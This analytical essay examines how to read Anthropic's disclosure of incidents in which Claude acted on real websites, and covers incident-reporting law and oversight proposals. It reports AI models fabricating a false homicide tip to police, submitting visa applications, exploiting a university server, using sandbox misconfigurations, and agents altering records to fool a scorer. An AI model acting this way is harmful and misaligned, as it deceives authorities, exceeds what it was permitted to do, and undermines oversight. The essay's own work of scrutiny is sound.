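On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published its report on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including sending the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Nobody outside the company had investigated most of these cases. Anthropic chose how to describe them, which causes to name and when to publish, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has reasons to make an incident look small, and readers have to allow for them without discarding everything the company wrote.

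### What a motive does to a statement

Suppose a reader thinks a faulty test setup and the model's own conduct are equally likely to be the main cause of an incident. The company then blames the setup. If it had nothing to gain either way, it might write this 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false. The likelihood ratio would be 9, and the reader should move from 50% to 90%. (These numbers are invented.)

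Now suppose the company would much rather blame the setup, and would do so 60% of the time even when the model was at fault. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the reader should raise their estimate only to 60%. If the company would blame the setup every time, whatever the truth, the reader should stay at 50%. A company's motive to slant its account makes the account less informative but doesn't make its explanation less likely, so the reader should not drop below 50% just because the company "would say that".

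An admission that goes against a company's commercial interest is stronger evidence than an explanation that serves it. In September, Anthropic conceded that Claude's actions in the four cybersecurity incidents were "misaligned". If a company would admit this 30% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, a reader who thought misalignment was 50% likely before the admission should think it 97% likely afterward.

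That calculation assumes that the admission hurts the company, but AI companies can gain from sounding worried. In a Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) story about a simulation in which Claude leaked information, Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, said that Anthropic "seems to have an incentive to say LLMs are very dangerous" while presenting itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger. The State of AI, a commentary site, describes such warnings as product differentiation. Anthropic also wants the industry to agree on a lawful way to pace the release of powerful models, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and alarming incidents support that policy. Incidents in which a model breaks into real companies also advertise its hacking ability.

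If Anthropic would call its model misaligned in 10% of cases where it wasn't, the admission raises the reader's confidence that the model was misaligned only to 75%. The admission is still evidence, but how much to discount it depends on whether the company was mainly addressing customers, investors, regulators or future employees.

### Misconfiguration and misalignment

"Misconfiguration" suggests a mistake that engineers can fix quickly, in a test that customers never see, while "misalignment" suggests a fault in the product. In July, Axios reported Anthropic's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left its exercises connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic was calling this a misconfiguration, and in the same report it called the models' actions misaligned; both words fit what happened.

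Word choice can also affect a count. In August, Anthropic wrote that in recent evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it had found no model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It had found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. If a model goes through a gap that engineers left by mistake, one person might count an escape and another a misconfiguration. Anthropic mentioned both findings, but a reader would have to see the cases to know whether the absence of escapes is reassuring.

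A company worried about a negligence lawsuit might avoid the word "misconfiguration", even though it sounds milder, because a misconfiguration is a mistake by the company or its contractor, which is roughly what the plaintiff has to prove. The company might prefer to stress how surprising the model's behavior was, although that becomes harder to argue with each new incident.

Trade secrets affect how much detail a company gives. It can fully explain a faulty network setting without helping competitors, but explaining a cause in training requires describing the training, which could help them. Even an honest company will therefore write more about setup faults, so the length of its explanation is a poor guide to how much a cause mattered.

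### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip after Anthropic asked it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was instructed never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. On July 18, on a police page about an unsolved homicide, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no such description. The model asked the police to get in touch, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form.

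"Misconfiguration" cannot explain this case, because a test on random web pages needs internet access. The fault lay in the instructions, the model's judgment, or both.

Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says this view may change. The details fit this explanation, since the false tip gained the model nothing and a serious hoaxer would probably have left a phone number. But they don't show whether the model thought the form was live. Outsiders could test that more easily than most claims about Claude's intent, because Haiku 4.5 is a released model. While Anthropic still offers it, anyone can build a copy of the page, add a line saying that detectives read every submission, and count how often the model still submits a tip. To match the original conditions, they would also need Anthropic's exact prompt.

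Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified so far "had minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting Claude's false tip "unacceptable". These statements are compatible because Anthropic was describing the consequences and the police were objecting to the delay. But Anthropic can take no credit for the small impact. The tip site had marked the submission as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). A more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate someone.

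The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, because an anonymous tip with no contact details looks much like any other. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected the attack on its own systems. With Anthropic's information, the police could find the tip in the site's records and confirm its date and what had become of it. They could not tell from the records which model had written it, what the model's instructions were, or whether it had sent similar tips elsewhere. Even this limited check depended on luck, since many email services delete spam after 30 days, and if the tip site had done the same, the police would have found nothing.

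Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the department dates the notice to October 7. Anthropic writes that it shared the finding on October 8, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Both dates may be right, since Anthropic and the police met the day after the first notice. Nine days is a long time to review one form submission when the police needed only its date and text to find it.

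The 72 days are more troubling. Anthropic found the tip 19 days after it had reported on its search of 481 million transcripts. Either the search had missed this test, or the tip had not seemed serious enough to follow up, a judgment the police plainly disagree with.

Claude also submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports a State Department official as saying that one dated from May and 19 from August, and that the department processed none of them. The August applications are hard to excuse. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 because Claude might have reached the internet, but it evidently left other tests connected without ensuring they couldn't submit official forms.

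For most of the other cases, readers have only Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal. In one, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. In another, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers cannot ask the university how much work the intrusion caused.

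*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, had said the activity was over. According to Aydogan, the task force had been told this by Anthropic, so its statement was weaker confirmation than it seemed.

Anthropic's actions are better evidence of how seriously it took the problem than the word "minimal". It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes much of its own research harder and suggests that it was not confident it had found every case. Pressure from the White House may have contributed to the decision.

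### The share sale and the lawsuit

Seventeen days after this report, on October 26, Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares. It had earlier submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share sales. A company about to sell shares would like its incidents to look small and solved, but the sale also makes some kinds of understatement legally risky, because investors can sue over a prospectus that misstates or leaves out something important. The State of AI notes that Anthropic had for years warned about AI risk with little consequence to itself, but is legally liable for the warnings it makes in a prospectus.

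A long list of risks in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company expects any of them. Companies can be sued for omitting a risk but rarely for including one, so their lawyers include nearly everything. Whether the prospectus says a risk has already occurred is more informative. A US appeals court has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a kind of data exposure as merely possible when it had already happened. Anyone comparing Anthropic's filing with its incident reports should therefore check whether the filing describes break-ins that took place or warns only that a model "could" gain unauthorized access.

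The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised the rating of risk from misaligned models in its risk reports, citing the incident disclosures, although it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of ‘very low’". A company that cared only about pleasing investors could have used those arguments to keep the rating unchanged.

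On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that month that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and that the plaintiffs cite company leaders' warnings about the technology as evidence. Whatever its merits, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to cut candid statements from future postmortems. If accounts published after November are vaguer about what models might do, the reason is more likely to be legal caution than safer models.

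Candor can also prompt government intervention. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted cloud computing analyst David Linthicum as saying that sudden interventions by the US government had a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

### Critics and reporters have interests too

Conrad Stosz of Transluce welcomed Anthropic's disclosure of the October cases but said it showed the need for independent, credible verification by third parties. Transluce does this work and would benefit from more demand for it. Stosz may still be right, just as a company may be right when its claims serve its commercial interests. METR may be gentler in its criticism because it needs future access, while a group that campaigns against AI development raises money and attention more easily when incidents sound severe.

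News outlets compete for readers. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police* (Sinkewicz, 2026), from Fox Business, emphasizes the lie in its headline, while *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026), from a local Fox station, emphasizes that the tip reached no one. "Eyewitness" somewhat overstates the model's claim, which was to have seen a person in the area, not the killing. Readers can check this because the text of the tip is public, unlike a transcript that a company has described but not released.

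### What the law requires after an incident

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice signed by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fills in the details of the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury after a loss of control or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for the 24-hour notice | No set period for keeping transcripts, and no access for outsiders |
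| RAISE Act | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as California |
| EU AI Act and code | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violations of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code signatories keep incident records for at least five years; regulators can demand documents |

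The false police tip would almost certainly have triggered none of these duties, because it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These laws also don't give someone in the position of the Philadelphia police a general right to hear from the company.

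The Hugging Face intrusion is a harder case under SB 53. Nobody was hurt, so the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, which is a claim about intent. The agents looked for ways past security checks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had altered records to fool a scorer, not a person. The developer has to decide first whether this counts, using transcripts that the state does not have. If it decides wrongly, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes, based on its revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune.

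SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. The rule probably wouldn't cover Anthropic's withdrawn claim about what Claude believed, because the claim doesn't appear to be about catastrophic risk and Anthropic appears to have made it reasonably and in good faith.

European regulators have the strongest powers. Under the code, developers should analyze an incident's root cause, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. Its enforcement powers include testing models itself or appointing outside experts to do so. But the duty to report still doesn't cover unreleased models like the one that led the Hugging Face intrusion.

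US federal policy changed quickly in the fall. On September 29 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). By October 9 the Super Intelligence Force was calling incident disclosure a national security obligation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces this demand to the visa applications. Companies must notify affected parties and fix the problem, a duty that would have covered the police if it had existed in July. The task force named no penalties but warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

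### Proposals for compulsory investigation

Even when a company must report an incident, the company itself still explains what happened. Some critics therefore want a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which can subpoena records but cannot punish. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight*.

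The US government has tried something similar for hacking. In 2023, intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. In a September post, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked through a file its software saved after a crash. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, kept asking for the evidence. In March 2024 Microsoft corrected the post to acknowledge it had found no such file containing the key, and the board's report criticized it for waiting so long. The board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. It also had no protection from politics, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

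Companies object that investigators would expose their secrets. Aviation law deals with a similar problem by barring the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings but letting it release the relevant parts of a transcript. An AI board could likewise read everything and quote only the parts needed to support its findings. This works less well when the cause lies in training, because the relevant part may itself be a trade secret. Readers would then have to trust the board as they now have to trust METR's redacted assessments, though the board, unlike METR, would not need the company's permission to return. The board would also hold transcripts that describe working attacks, which would make it a target for hackers.

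Cost is easier to manage. The brief outside investigation at OpenAI cost much less than a major crash inquiry would. A board could not investigate every mistaken form submission, so it would need a severity threshold and the freedom to choose some cases below it.

The objection about deterring voluntary disclosure deserves the most weight. Anthropic found the October cases by looking for them, and a company that expects subpoenas whenever it finds something may look less. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company 1 unit and having somebody else reveal it costs 10. If the company cared only about these costs, it would disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 10%. Punishing the incident itself might raise the cost of disclosure to 5, and the company would then disclose only if the chance of exposure was above 50%. Punishing concealment instead might leave the cost of disclosure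 at 1 and raise the cost of exposure to 100, and the company would then disclose whenever the chance of exposure was above 1%.

The police had almost no chance of discovering on their own that Claude had written the tip, so Anthropic's disclosure suggests that it cared about more than these costs, or that it expected an employee or METR to find the case. Google waited longer to disclose that its Gemini model had guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May. According to The Verge, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, Google did so only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. When disclosure is voluntary, the companies that search hardest for misbehavior and publish the most about it can look the most dangerous.

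To encourage reporting, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly protect companies that report incidents promptly and reserve large fines for those that hide incidents or delete the records.

Even a board with subpoena power could not have opened a case on the Philadelphia tip in July, because nobody at the police department or Anthropic had noticed it. Investigators would also need companies to search their transcripts regularly and keep them for much longer than the 72 days it took Anthropic to find this one.
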